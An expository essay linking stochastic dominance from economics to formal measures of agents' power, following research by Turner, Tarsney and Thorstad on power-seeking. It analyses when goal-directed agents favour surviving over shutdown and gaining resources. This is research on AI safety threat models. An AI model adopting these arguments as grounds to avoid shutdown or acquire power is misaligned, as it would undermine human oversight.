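# Stochastic dominance and its relaxations as models for comparing the power of agents' states

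## Lotteries, goals and the power of a state

Stochastic dominance is a method for ranking risky options without knowing exactly what the chooser wants. Economists developed most of it in the 1960s and 1970s, largely to compare investments. Investors who weigh gains and losses quite differently may still agree on which of two investments is better, and the method ranks only the pairs on which they agree. This can leave many pairs unranked, so later writers relaxed the method by excluding investors with very extreme tastes.

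A similar problem comes up with agents, which are people, robots or programs that pursue goals. Some positions, such as having money or being free to move about, help with almost any goal, while others, such as sitting in a locked room, help with hardly any. Power here means how well a position serves a range of possible goals. Ranking positions by power, like ranking investments, is hard because the answer depends on goals that the person doing the ranking may not know. No published work seems to have applied the relaxed forms of stochastic dominance to power, so the connection between the two theories has to be derived from their definitions.

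### Outcomes, lotteries and utility

An outcome is one way things can turn out. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, so a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing and a choice of career are both lotteries. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities.

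Two people can choose differently between the coin toss and a certain $40 without either making a mistake. Someone whose utility is the dollar amount has an expected utility of 50 from the toss and 40 from the sure thing, so they will toss. Someone whose utility is the square root of the dollar amount has an expected utility of 5 from the toss and about 6.3 from the sure thing, so they will take the $40.

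The cumulative distribution function of a lottery over numbers gives, for each number x, the probability of getting x or less. For the coin toss, it jumps to 1/2 at $0 and stays there until $100, where it reaches 1. For the sure $40, it is 0 below $40 and 1 from there on. The function only makes sense for outcomes that have an order, such as sums of money. "The robot ends up in the garden" and "the robot ends up in the closet" have no order until a utility function assigns them numbers.

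Most choices come in sequence, with chance events in between. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models this with a decision tree, in which the agent chooses at some points and chance determines what happens at others. A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice point, and so determines a lottery over final outcomes. Each position in the tree therefore has a set of lotteries, one per strategy, and its value to the agent is the expected utility of the best lottery in the set. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, but is sceptical of one common argument for this assumption, that optimisation would weed out agents who expose themselves to sure losses. The assumption concerns how an agent pursues its goals and leaves open what those goals are.

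One more term. A partial order is a consistent ranking that may leave some pairs unranked: if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C, but A and some D may have no ranking either way. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of a wealthy person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can go anywhere. Each has an advantage that the other lacks. (Mathematicians usually reserve "partial order" for rankings without ties between different items, and call the looser kind a preorder. Rankings of power do produce ties, and the looser kind is the one meant here.)

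### A robot in four places

Formal work on power mostly uses Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step choice. Each has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the chosen action. The agent's goal is a reward function, which assigns each state a number that the agent receives at every step it spends there. Later rewards are discounted by a rate γ between 0 and 1, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t.

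A robot stands in a hall with two one-way doors and must take one of them at the next step. The left door leads to a closet with no way out. The right door leads to a workshop connected to a garden. The robot can stay in either place as long as it likes, and can cross between them in one step. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses a slightly larger layout of this kind. Instead of the closet, it has an inescapable terminal state, which is a common way to model shutdown.

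A policy tells the robot what to do in each state. For a given reward function, the optimal value of a state is the largest discounted total reward the robot can collect under any policy starting there, including that state's own reward. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the rewards are 0 in the hall, 0.5 in the closet, 0.2 in the workshop and 0.8 in the garden. In the closet the robot collects 0.5 at every step forever, so the closet's optimal value is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The garden's is 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. From the workshop, the best plan is to go straight to the garden and stay there, so the workshop's optimal value is 0.2 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.4.

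| State | Reward | Optimal value | Attainable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 | 6.66 | 0.74 |
| Closet | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Workshop | 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| Garden | 0.8 | 8 | 0.8 |

The last column needs some explaining.

### Attainable value and POWER

Optimal value is a poor measure of what a state lets an agent do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the two faults that Turner and colleagues set out to fix. One is that optimal value tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. The same closet is worth 5 when γ is 0.9, 50 when γ is 0.99 and 500 when γ is 0.999.

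The other fault is that optimal value includes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer affect. For example, the robot has the same possible futures from the workshop and the garden, since from either one it can stay or move to the other in one step. Their optimal values are 7.4 and 8, but both are 7.2 once the current reward is subtracted.

Attainable value makes both repairs. For a reward function R, with V(s) for the optimal value of state s, it is

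(1 − γ)/γ × [V(s) − R(s)].

The factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, turns the remaining total into a weighted average. From the next step onwards, rewards are weighted by γ, γ², γ³ and so on, and these weights add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by the factor changes the weights to 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on, which add up to 1. Attainable value therefore lies between the lowest and the highest reward, whatever the discount rate.

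It also follows that every policy amounts to a lottery over states. From the hall, the plan "go right, cross to the garden, stay there" puts weight 0.1 on the workshop and 0.9 on the garden, so its expected reward is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74, the figure in the table. Attainable value is thus the expected utility of the best available lottery, which is how Tarsney values a position in a decision tree. The two frameworks differ in details such as discounting and rewards at every step, but they match on this point, so what economists know about comparing lotteries can be applied here.

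All of this is for one goal. Turner and colleagues start from a view of power with a long history in philosophy, the ability to achieve a range of goals, and take the average of attainable value over a probability distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)].

E stands for the average over reward functions drawn from the chosen distribution. The agent picks the best policy for each goal before the average is taken. This order matters because a robot that had to commit to one policy before learning its goal would gain nothing from a second room with the same average reward as the first.

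POWER also assumes that the agent finds the best policy, however hard it is to find. Turner and colleagues admit that this can give odd results. For example, there is some policy under which a person buys the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that the person has the power to win the lottery. They offer a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. The definitions here follow the original version because it is simpler to reason with.

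### One option against two

Turner and colleagues calculate POWER for the case where each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. In the closet the robot has one future, so its attainable value is the closet's reward, and the closet's POWER is the average of that reward, 1/2.

From the workshop, the robot can go to whichever of the two rooms has the higher reward and stay there, so its attainable value is the larger of two independent draws. The larger draw is at most v only when both draws are, which has probability v². The cumulative distribution function is therefore v², and the density is 2v. The average is the integral of 2v² from 0 to 1, so the workshop has POWER 2/3 for any γ.

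If the robot can reach any of n rooms in one step and stay there, the same calculation gives n/(n + 1). Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves more generally that when rewards are independent and identically distributed, POWER is at least the expected value of one draw from the reward distribution and at most the expected maximum of as many draws as there are states.

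Turner and colleagues include an intermediate case, a state where the agent can stay put or visit a neighbouring state from which it must return immediately. The state's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. As γ falls towards 0, the agent gives less weight to the forced return, and POWER rises towards 2/3.

### Other distributions of goals

The figures 1/2 and 2/3 come from one distribution of goals. Turner and colleagues state that POWER is sensitive to this choice, since the terminal state has maximal POWER if all the probability is on the goal that rewards only that state. In the robot's case, the closet would then score 1 and the workshop 0.

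Goals that reward only the closet can reverse the order even when they are a small minority. Turner proves that when a distribution of goals is a mixture of two others, POWER under the mixture is the same mixture of the two POWER values. Suppose a fraction θ of goals give the closet a reward of 1 and reward nothing else, and the rest are drawn from the uniform distribution as before. Then the closet has POWER θ + (1 − θ)/2 and the workshop has 2(1 − θ)/3. The two are equal at θ = 1/7, and the closet has more POWER when θ is larger. At θ = 1/5, for example, the closet has 0.6 and the workshop has about 0.53.

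The reversal can also happen without putting a large share of the probability on one unusual goal. Suppose the rewards are still independent, but the closet's reward has the cumulative distribution function v³ instead of v. Every room can still have any reward between 0 and 1, but high rewards are more likely in the closet. The closet's average reward is then 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the workshop.

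Small errors about the distribution don't change which state ranks higher in this example. Turner shows that, for rewards between 0 and 1, changing the distribution of goals changes a state's POWER by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any one event. The workshop leads by 1/6 under the uniform distribution, so it keeps its lead under any distribution less than 1/12 away. But someone who knows almost nothing about the agent's goals may well be off by more than that.

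A natural reply is to require that the distribution stay the same when rewards are swapped among the rooms. The closet's reward then has the same average as the workshop's, and the better of workshop and garden averages at least as much, so the closet's POWER is no higher than the workshop's. This rules out both reversals above, but it depends heavily on what counts as one state, as an example from Thorstad shows. The example replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent can only move between harmless internal processes such as counting sheep. Dreamland then ranks higher by number of options. The closet can be changed in the same way. If it is divided into three corners, the robot can reach and keep any of them in one step, and each corner's reward is drawn independently, the closet's POWER rises to 3/4. If every goal instead gives the three corners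 the same reward, it drops back to 1/2. Thorstad thinks a sophisticated agent would value such near-identical states similarly. That seems right, but it is a substantive claim about the agent's goals and doesn't follow from symmetry between states.

Oberman instead drops the distribution altogether. One state is at least as powerful as another when its optimal value is at least as high for every utility function. Any score that respects this ranking, such as POWER, also orders the pairs it leaves unranked, and such scores can disagree only about those pairs. If optimal value includes the current reward, the ranking never applies to two different states of the same process, because a goal that rewards only state B always favours starting in B over arriving there later. With attainable value, which excludes the current reward, some states can be ranked.

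Only two of the robot's six pairs of states can be ranked in a way that holds for every goal. The hall ranks at least as high as the closet, since the robot can walk from the hall into the closet at the next step and stay there. The workshop and the garden tie. The other four pairs stay unranked because a goal that rewards only the closet and a goal that rewards only the garden order them in opposite ways. Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion for decision trees in general, that ranking all of an agent's options by power requires substantive information about its final goals. A score such as POWER ranks every pair, but someone has to choose the distribution of goals it depends on. A ranking that holds for every goal needs no such choice but may leave most pairs unranked.

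Economists face the same problem when they do not know an investor's utility function. They choose a class of utility functions, such as all those that never decrease as money increases, and rank one lottery above another only if its expected utility is at least as high for every function in the class. With a narrower class they can rank more pairs of lotteries, but the ranking may not hold for an investor whose utility function is outside the class.

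## First- and second-order stochastic dominance

When outcomes are sums of money or years of life, almost everyone agrees that more is at least as good as less. First-order stochastic dominance (FSD) assumes nothing else about preferences, so its class contains every utility function that never decreases. Comparing two lotteries' cumulative distribution functions is enough to determine whether all these utility functions rank one lottery at least as high as the other.

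Write F and G for these functions, and use the same letters for the lotteries themselves. F dominates G by FSD when

F(t) ≤ G(t) for every t.

F(t) is the probability of getting t or less, so the lower curve is the better one. Whatever amount someone names, F gives at least as good a chance as G of getting more than that. (Some writers also require F to be strictly lower somewhere, so that no lottery dominates itself.)

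Leshno and Levy (2004), in *Stochastic Dominance and Medical Decision Making*, compare two imaginary treatments by how many years patients live.

| Years lived | Probability under F | Probability under G | F(t) | G(t) | G(t) − F(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
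| 5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Treatment F dominates treatment G because the last column is never negative. This is hard to see from the probabilities alone. For example, G gives twice the chance of living exactly five years that F does.

### The integral formula

One formula connects the two curves to expected utility. Think of an outcome as a climb that starts at the lowest possible amount, a, and stops wherever the lottery lands. A small step from t to t + dt adds u′(t)dt to the person's utility, where u′ is the slope of the utility function, or how much one more unit is worth at that point. The person takes this step only if the outcome is above t, which has probability 1 − F(t). Adding up the steps from a to the highest possible amount, b, gives the expected utility of F:

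E_F u = u(a) + ∫ u′(t)[1 − F(t)] dt.

The same holds for G. When one expression is subtracted from the other, u(a) and the 1s cancel, which leaves

E_F u − E_G u = ∫ u′(t)[G(t) − F(t)] dt.

Lecture notes such as Princeton University's *Stochastic Dominance* (2007) reach the same result through integration by parts. If f is the density of F, then ∫ u(t)f(t) dt equals u(b)F(b) − u(a)F(a) − ∫ u′(t)F(t) dt. Since F(a) is 0 and F(b) is 1, this equals u(b) − ∫ u′(t)F(t) dt, and u(b) cancels when we subtract one distribution's expected utility from the other's.

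The formula separates the lotteries, which are known, from the person's tastes, which aren't. The difference G(t) − F(t) depends only on the lotteries, and is the probability that F yields more than t minus the probability that G does. The person's tastes enter only through u′, which weights this difference at each t. If utility equals the amount, every weight is 1, and the integral is the difference between the two lotteries' averages.

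Courtault, Crettez and Hayek (2006), in *Characterization of Stochastic Dominance for Discrete Random Variables*, prove the version for lotteries with finitely many outcomes, where the integral becomes a sum over the gaps between neighbouring outcomes. For the two treatments it is

E_F u − E_G u = 0.01[u(2) − u(1)] + 0.11[u(3) − u(2)] + 0.01[u(4) − u(3)] + 0.05[u(6) − u(5)].

If someone values every year equally, each bracket is 1 and the total is 0.18, the difference between the two life expectancies of 3.45 and 3.27 years. Other people will weight the years differently, but as long as they don't count any extra year as a loss, no term is negative, so the total isn't either. The same reasoning proves one half of the equivalence for any pair of distributions, because the integral can't be negative if G − F and u′ are never negative.

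For the other half, suppose F is higher than G at some amount t*. MIT's *Stochastic Dominance* lecture notes consider a person who cares only about getting more than t*, with utility 1 above t* and 0 otherwise. This person's expected utility is the probability of getting more than t*, which is 1 − F(t*) under F and 1 − G(t*) under G. The second probability is larger, so the person prefers G. F therefore does not dominate G if it is higher than G at even one amount.

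A utility function without a sudden jump also works, and may be more realistic. The Princeton notes use one with a slope of 1 wherever F is the higher curve and a tiny positive slope everywhere else. Someone with this utility function always prefers more to less, and still prefers G if the smaller slope is close enough to zero.

### Raising outcomes

We can also see FSD without calculus by lining up 100 patients, whose lives under treatment G match its probabilities exactly, from the shortest life to the longest. We then give each patient the length of life at the same place in the line under treatment F. One patient goes from one year to two, eleven go from two to three, one goes from three to four, and five go from five to six. The other 82 live as long as before, so no one's life is shorter under F. The numbers of patients who gain a year at each step are the weights in the sum above,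 counted in patients.

In general, if both curves rise continuously, the rule is to replace an outcome x of G with

y = F⁻¹(G(x)).

G(x) is the rank of outcome x under G, and y = F⁻¹(G(x)) is the outcome with the same rank under F. Replacing each x with its y gives a lottery with exactly the distribution F, and when F dominates G, y is never less than x. Mathematicians call this a coupling because both lotteries depend on the same draw. Anyone who likes more at least as much as less will accept the exchange of x for y, so everyone in the class ranks F at least as high as G.

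Two real lotteries need not be coupled in this way, however. Suppose F pays $11 if a fair coin lands tails and nothing if it lands heads, while G pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails. F dominates G, but a person who chose F and saw heads would wish they had chosen G. FSD compares the probabilities of payoffs before the toss, so the dominant lottery can still pay less on a particular toss.

### Second-order dominance

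Many people value each extra unit less than the one before. Their utility functions are concave, meaning u′ never increases, so they never prefer a gamble to getting its average for certain. Second-order stochastic dominance (SSD) ranks lotteries for everyone whose utility function is non-decreasing and concave.

The test uses a running total of the difference between the curves:

D(x) = ∫ [G(t) − F(t)] dt, from a to x.

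F dominates G by SSD when D(x) is at least 0 for every x. F's curve may now lie above G's in places, provided that, up to every x, the total area where it lies below G's is at least as large as the total area where it lies above.

A smaller example from Leshno and Levy has treatment F giving two or four years of life with equal chances, and treatment G giving one or five. FSD doesn't rank them, since G has the worse worst case and the better best case. G − F is 1/2 between one and two years and −1/2 between four and five, so D rises to 1/2, stays there, and falls back to 0 at five years. It never goes below 0, and F dominates G by SSD. In terms of utility,

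E_F u − E_G u = ½[u(2) − u(1)] − ½[u(5) − u(4)].

For anyone with a concave utility function, the second year of life is worth at least as much as the fifth. If utility is the square root of the number of years, the second year adds about 0.41 and the fifth about 0.24. If utility is the square of the number of years, which is not concave, the fifth year is worth more than the second, and G has the higher expected utility, 13 to 10.

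The proof that SSD matches the agreement of this whole class takes one more integration by parts. Since D′ is G − F, the integral formula becomes

E_F u − E_G u = u′(b)D(b) + ∫ [−u″(x)]D(x) dx,

where u″ is the slope of u′, and D(b) is the average of F minus the average of G. With a concave, non-decreasing utility function, neither u′(b) nor −u″ is ever negative. So if D is never negative, the whole right-hand side is at least 0.

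Now suppose D is negative at some x*. Take the utility function min(x, x*), which has slope 1 below x* and 0 above. The original integral formula gives E_F u − E_G u = D(x*), which is negative, so a person with this utility function prefers G. We can round off the corner at x* without changing the preference. Courtault and colleagues use a function of this shape in their proof. So whenever F fails to dominate G by SSD, someone with a flat-topped utility function of this kind prefers G.

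### Mean-preserving spreads

Hadar and Russell, Hanoch and Levy, and Rothschild and Stiglitz (*Increasing Risk*, 1970) turned these ideas into a working theory in three papers from 1969 and 1970. Leshno and Levy report that the three papers were independent, and that Karamata had proved a very similar theorem in 1932 for lotteries with equal averages. According to Levy's *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility* (1992), stochastic dominance began to be widely used in economics, finance and other fields only with these papers.

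Rothschild and Stiglitz asked when one lottery is riskier than another with the same average. One natural answer is that the riskier lottery is the safer one plus noise that averages zero whatever the safer lottery's outcome. The two treatments in the last example fit this description. Suppose a patient who would live two years under F instead lives one year with probability 3/4 and five years with probability 1/4, which keeps the average at two. A patient who would live four years instead lives one year with probability 1/4 and five with probability 3/4, which keeps the average at four. Half of all patients now live one year and half live five, which is treatment G. A risk-averse patient would turn down both exchanges, and so prefers F. Economists call G a mean-preserving spread of F.

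Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that when two lotteries have the same average, one is a mean-preserving spread of the other exactly when no risk-averse person prefers it. Wolitzky's *Comparing Risky Prospects* gives a more general result that also covers lotteries with different averages. F second-order stochastically dominates G exactly when G can be made from F by lowering some outcomes, or none, and then adding noise that averages zero.

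Rothschild and Stiglitz also tried to build G from F by moving probability outwards in small steps. This part of their argument contained an error, though it does not affect the link between noise and risk aversion. Each step moved probability among four outcomes. Abe (2024), in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, explains that two earlier papers had described a gap in the proof as fixable, but Deb and Seo found a counterexample in 2011. The result holds if each step instead takes probability from one outcome and splits it between a lower and a higher one, keeping the average fixed.

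Variance gives a different ranking. The Princeton notes compare a lottery that pays 0, 2, 4 or 6 with equal chances to one that pays 0.1, 3 or 5.9 with equal chances. Both have a mean of 3, and their variances are 5.00 and 5.61. A risk-averse person whose utility has slope 2 up to 3 and slope 1 beyond it prefers the second lottery despite its larger variance, because its expected utility is 5.03 and the first lottery's is 5.00.

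### Pairs that neither order ranks

Leshno and Levy give a medical choice on which reasonable people could disagree. Early surgery carries a 4% chance of immediate death and otherwise gives five years of life. Without it, the patient lives exactly 4.7 years. The integral formula gives

E_surgery u − E_no surgery u = 0.96[u(5) − u(4.7)] − 0.04[u(4.7) − u(0)].

A patient whose utility is the number of years lived prefers surgery, which gives an average of 4.8 years against 4.7 without it. A patient whose utility is the square root of years slightly prefers no surgery, with an expected utility of 2.17 against 2.15. Both patients have concave utility functions (a straight line counts as concave) but they disagree, so neither FSD nor SSD ranks the treatments.

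There are two quick ways to spot pairs like this. A lottery can't dominate another, by either order, if its worst outcome is lower, because D turns negative as soon as that outcome is reached. It also can't dominate if its average is lower, because D(b) is then negative. Surgery has the lower worst outcome and the higher average, so neither option can dominate. The same is true whenever one option has a better average but a worse worst case, as is often the case with investments. Wolitzky says that most pairs of distributions are unranked by either order.

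An option can fail to dominate another by FSD or SSD no matter how large its advantage is. Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, compare one dollar for certain with a lottery that pays a million dollars with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise. They expect every person in any sample to choose the lottery, but it doesn't dominate the dollar by either criterion because its worst outcome is zero.

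The utility function min(x, 1), which rises up to one dollar and is flat above, blocks dominance. Someone with this utility function values a million dollars, or a billion, no more than one dollar, so the lottery has an expected utility of 0.99 with either prize, while the certain dollar has 1.

The formula shows how unusual a person must be to take the dollar:

E_lottery u − E_dollar u = 0.99[u(1,000,000) − u(1)] − 0.01[u(1) − u(0)].

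This is negative only if the first dollar is worth more than 99 times as much as the next 999,999 dollars combined, or about 99 million times as much as the average dollar among them. Leshno and Levy call such preferences extreme and propose excluding them. That is hard to dispute for money, but utility that stops rising past some point is less strange for other goals. For example, a robot that only needs enough charge to get back to its dock gains nothing from a fuller battery.

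A better worst case does not guarantee second-order dominance either. In another of their examples, X pays 9, 15, 30 or 1,000,000 with equal chances, and Y pays 5, 20, 25 or 30. X has the higher worst outcome and an average of about 250,000, against 20 for Y. But D is −1/4 at 20, and a person with utility min(x, 20) prefers Y, which has an expected utility of 16.25 against 16 for X. X has a small shortfall between 15 and 20, which no increase in its top prize can make up for.

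### Smaller classes of utility functions

SSD uses a smaller class of utility functions than FSD, so it ranks every pair that FSD ranks and some others, such as the choice between two or four years of life and one or five. *Characterizing Fractional Degree Stochastic Dominance by Invariance Laws* (Mao, Wang and Zhao) defines a sequence of orders, each with a smaller class than the last. Third-order dominance, for example, adds the condition that the third derivative of the utility function is never negative.

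SSD considers only risk-averse utility functions, which may leave out real people. Whether it suits medical choices depends on whether patients are risk-averse about years of life, and Leshno and Levy cite conflicting studies. McNeil and colleagues found that most patients were risk-averse, but Verhoef and colleagues found that most had an S-shaped utility function, which is convex up to some hoped-for length of life and concave beyond it. A patient whose utility is convex up to five years would choose the treatment that gives either one year or five, even though SSD ranks it lower.

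A class with a single utility function ranks every pair, but only for people with that function. Leshno and Levy propose a much milder restriction. They keep both cautious and risk-loving people, and exclude only those whose utility rises far more steeply in some places than in others. The limit on this variation in steepness depends on how much of the area between the two curves goes against the ranking.

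## Rankings of power that hold whatever the goal

FSD requires agreement only among people who like more at least as much as less. The corresponding ranking for power is goal-by-goal dominance, which requires one state to offer at least as much attainable value as another for every goal. As with FSD, this can be tested without considering goals, because state A dominates state B exactly when the agent can get from A every lottery it can get from B.

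### Comparing sets of lotteries

If every lottery available from state B is also available from state A, then the best lottery from B for any given goal is available from A too, so the agent does at least as well from A.

The other half depends on the shape of the sets. With three outcomes, a lottery is a list of three probabilities, and all such lists form a triangle whose corners are the certain outcomes. An agent that can get two lotteries can also get any mixture of them, by choosing at random between the strategies that produce them. The set of available lotteries is therefore convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. As Tarsney notes, it also includes its boundary, because a finite tree has only finitely many strategies that don't randomise.

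Now suppose some lottery x is available from B but not from A. Let y be the lottery in A's set that is nearest to x, and consider the goal u = x − y, which assigns each outcome the difference between its two probabilities. For every lottery z in A's set,

(x − y)·(z − y) ≤ 0,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. If this were positive, a small step from y towards z would lead closer to x, and convexity keeps that step inside A's set. So u·z is at most u·y, which is less than u·x. An agent with goal u therefore does better from B. *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers* (2026) gives the argument in this short form, and Border (2016), in *Separating Hyperplane Theorems*, proves a more general version for two convex sets that don't meet.

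Suppose the robot is in the hall, with γ at 0.9. Listing the closet, workshop and garden in that order, it can get the lotteries (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0.1, 0.9) and their mixtures. From the workshop it can get (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and their mixtures. It can't get (0, 0, 1) from the hall because it must spend a step in the workshop before reaching the garden. The nearest lottery available from the hall is (0, 0.1, 0.9), and subtracting it from (0, 0, 1) gives u = (0, −0.1, 0.1). Adding 0.1 to each number and multiplying by 5 turns u into (0.5, 0, 1) without changing any preference. With these rewards, the robot can get at most 0.9 from the hall and 1 from the workshop.

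The workshop doesn't dominate the hall either, since the robot can't get from the workshop to the closet. Two states are unranked whenever each offers a lottery that the other lacks, because each is then better for some goal. When the agent has no further choices, each set contains a single lottery, and dominance holds only if the two lotteries are the same. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, proves for this case that if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each one.

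A very small trade-off is enough to prevent dominance. Suppose that from state A an agent can bring about any of 99 outcomes for certain, or try for a hundredth, which occurs with probability 0.99. If the attempt fails, the first outcome occurs. From state B the agent can only get the hundredth outcome, which is certain. A does not dominate B, because B is better for goals that rank the hundredth outcome highest, though by at most 0.01 if utilities lie between 0 and 1. If utilities are independent and uniform on that range, only one goal in a hundred favors B, and the average value is about 0.99 from A and 0.5 from B.

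If a goal blocks a ranking, goals close to it do too, so we can't dismiss blocking goals as isolated cases. This follows from Border's observation that when a lottery lies outside a set like these, an open region of linear functions separates it from the set.

### Goals chosen at random

Tarsney asks which position an agent is more likely to choose if it must choose between two positions in a finite decision tree and we know nothing about its goal. This replaces the requirement that a ranking hold for every goal.

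The answer depends on the probability distribution of goals, and Tarsney places three conditions on it. The distribution must be symmetric, so that swapping utilities among outcomes does not change the probabilities. It must be regular, which means that every region of goals with positive volume has positive probability. It must also be almost surely non-uniform, which means that the agent values all outcomes equally with probability zero, since such an agent would in effect have no goals. There are at least three outcomes, with utilities between 0 and 1. The utilities need not be independent or uniformly distributed.

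A random agent has a goal drawn from such a distribution, maximises expected utility, and picks at random between equally good options. Tarsney defines three grades of instrumental convergence, the idea that many different final goals favour the same means. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if a random agent choosing between two positions is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

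Tarsney proposes four ways to rank positions by power. The original propositions for the two permuted relations need a restriction that they lack, and the last column of the table includes it.

| Relation | When position A ranks above position B | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | Chooses A more often than B |
| Interiority | B's lotteries all lie in the interior of A's set | Chooses A with probability 1 |
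| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling outcomes | Chooses A at least as often as B, if the relabelling swaps outcomes in pairs |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling outcomes | Chooses A more often than B, if the relabelling swaps outcomes in pairs |

### Inclusion and interiority

Inclusion is goal-by-goal dominance without ties. It is strictly but not absolutely convergent (Tarsney's Proposition 1). The smaller set is not better under any goal. By the nearest-point argument, the larger set is better by a margin δ under some goal u, and it is also better under every goal whose utilities all differ from u's by less than δ/2. These goals fill a region of positive volume, so the larger set is better with some positive probability q. Otherwise the two sets are equally good and the agent tosses a coin, so it chooses the larger set with probability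 q + (1 − q)/2, which is more than 1/2.

For example, one position may guarantee outcome o₁ while another lets the agent choose between o₁ and o₂. If no two outcomes have the same utility, half of all goals favour o₂. The agent then has a three in four chance of taking the position that offers the choice.

Gathering free information is a less obvious case of inclusion. Suppose the garden is behind one of two doors and the closet behind the other, and the robot does not know which. If it can't look first, every strategy gives an even chance of each. If it can look, it can get either one for certain, and it can still get the even chance by ignoring what it saw. Tarsney relates this to I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value for someone who maximises expected utility. Survival is also a case of inclusion if we assume that a surviving agent can do nothing and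 so get whatever lottery its destruction would have produced.

Interiority is a stronger condition, which requires that each lottery available from the weaker position still be available from the stronger one after a small change in any direction. By Proposition 2, a random agent then chooses the stronger position with probability 1. This is because moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one improves the weaker position's best lottery, and the improved lottery is available from the stronger position.

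Suppose the weaker position gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, and the stronger one lets the agent raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, which leaves 1/4 for each of the others. If the outcomes have utilities 0, m and 1, with m between 0 and 1, the weaker position has an expected utility of (1 + m)/3 and the stronger one (2 + m)/4. The difference is (2 − m)/12, which is always positive.

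The agent would even take a risk to reach the stronger position. If an attempt fails with probability p, and failure leads to the worst outcome, the agent will accept a p of up to 1/3 when m is 0 and up to 1/9 when m is 1. So every agent with a preference among these outcomes would accept any risk below 1/9. Inclusion doesn't guarantee this, because an agent may have no use for the extra lotteries.

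Money, energy and computing power might give an agent this kind of all-round advantage, though Tarsney concedes that the claim is heavily idealised. Survival is also supposed to give it, except when the lottery after the agent's destruction lies exactly on the boundary of the survivor's set. These exceptions may be quite common. A lottery that gives some outcome zero probability is always on the boundary, because a small change in one direction would make that probability negative. If one outcome is that the robot waters the garden, destroying the robot makes that outcome impossible, so survival ranks higher only by inclusion.

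Both relations apply rarely. Tarsney accepts that most if not all choices involve trade-offs, so few real options will satisfy either of them.

### Relabelling outcomes

When we don't know which outcomes an agent wants, it seems natural to ignore which ones it can bring about and consider only how much choice it has. Permuted inclusion does this. For example, swapping the labels "closet" and "workshop" turns the closet's one lottery into one of the workshop's, so the workshop ranks higher. If no two rooms have the same utility, the closet is the best of the three with probability 1/3. A random agent therefore chooses the workshop with probability 2/3, although goal-by-goal dominance doesn't rank the two.

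Turner and colleagues had already used this idea. They say that one state's options "contain a copy" of another's if some relabelling turns the second set into part of the first. They then take any bounded distribution of goals and permute which states get which rewards in every possible way. They prove that the state with more options has the higher POWER in at least as many of these permuted versions as the other state does.

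Thorstad objects that we can't directly infer from such results how any one agent will behave. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down, even if it would choose another state under most permutations of those values. Results about random agents apply to a real agent only to the extent that we have reason to treat its goal as a random draw.

Tarsney's Proposition 3 says that permuted inclusion is weakly convergent but neither strictly nor absolutely so. The counterexample to strict convergence is a choice between going up and going down:

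- Going up gives outcomes o₁, o₂ and o₃ with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.
- Going down gives a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6).

Swapping o₁ and o₂ turns the upper lottery into the first of the two lower ones, so going down offers strictly more options. But all three lotteries give o₃ the same probability and differ only in how they split the rest between o₁ and o₂. An agent that prefers o₁ goes up, and one that prefers o₂ goes down. These preferences are equally likely by symmetry, and the extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have gone down anyway.

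Tarsney argues that under a symmetric distribution over goals, a random agent is as likely to prefer a set of lotteries to its relabelled copy as the reverse. This is true when the relabelling swaps outcomes in pairs, because each goal that favours the original then has a partner, with its utilities swapped in the same way, that favours the copy. It can fail for other relabellings, so weak convergence needs a restriction.

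Permuted inclusion can treat two lotteries as equally powerful even when most goals favor one of them. This can happen when three outcomes change places in a cycle, as when (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) becomes (1/6, 1/2, 1/3). Suppose nearly all goals give one outcome utility 0 and the other two utility 1, with each outcome equally likely to be the bad one. If the third outcome is bad, the original lottery is worth 5/6 and the rotated one 2/3. If the second is bad, they are worth 2/3 and 1/2, and if the first is bad, 1/2 and 5/6. The agent therefore prefers the original about two times in three.

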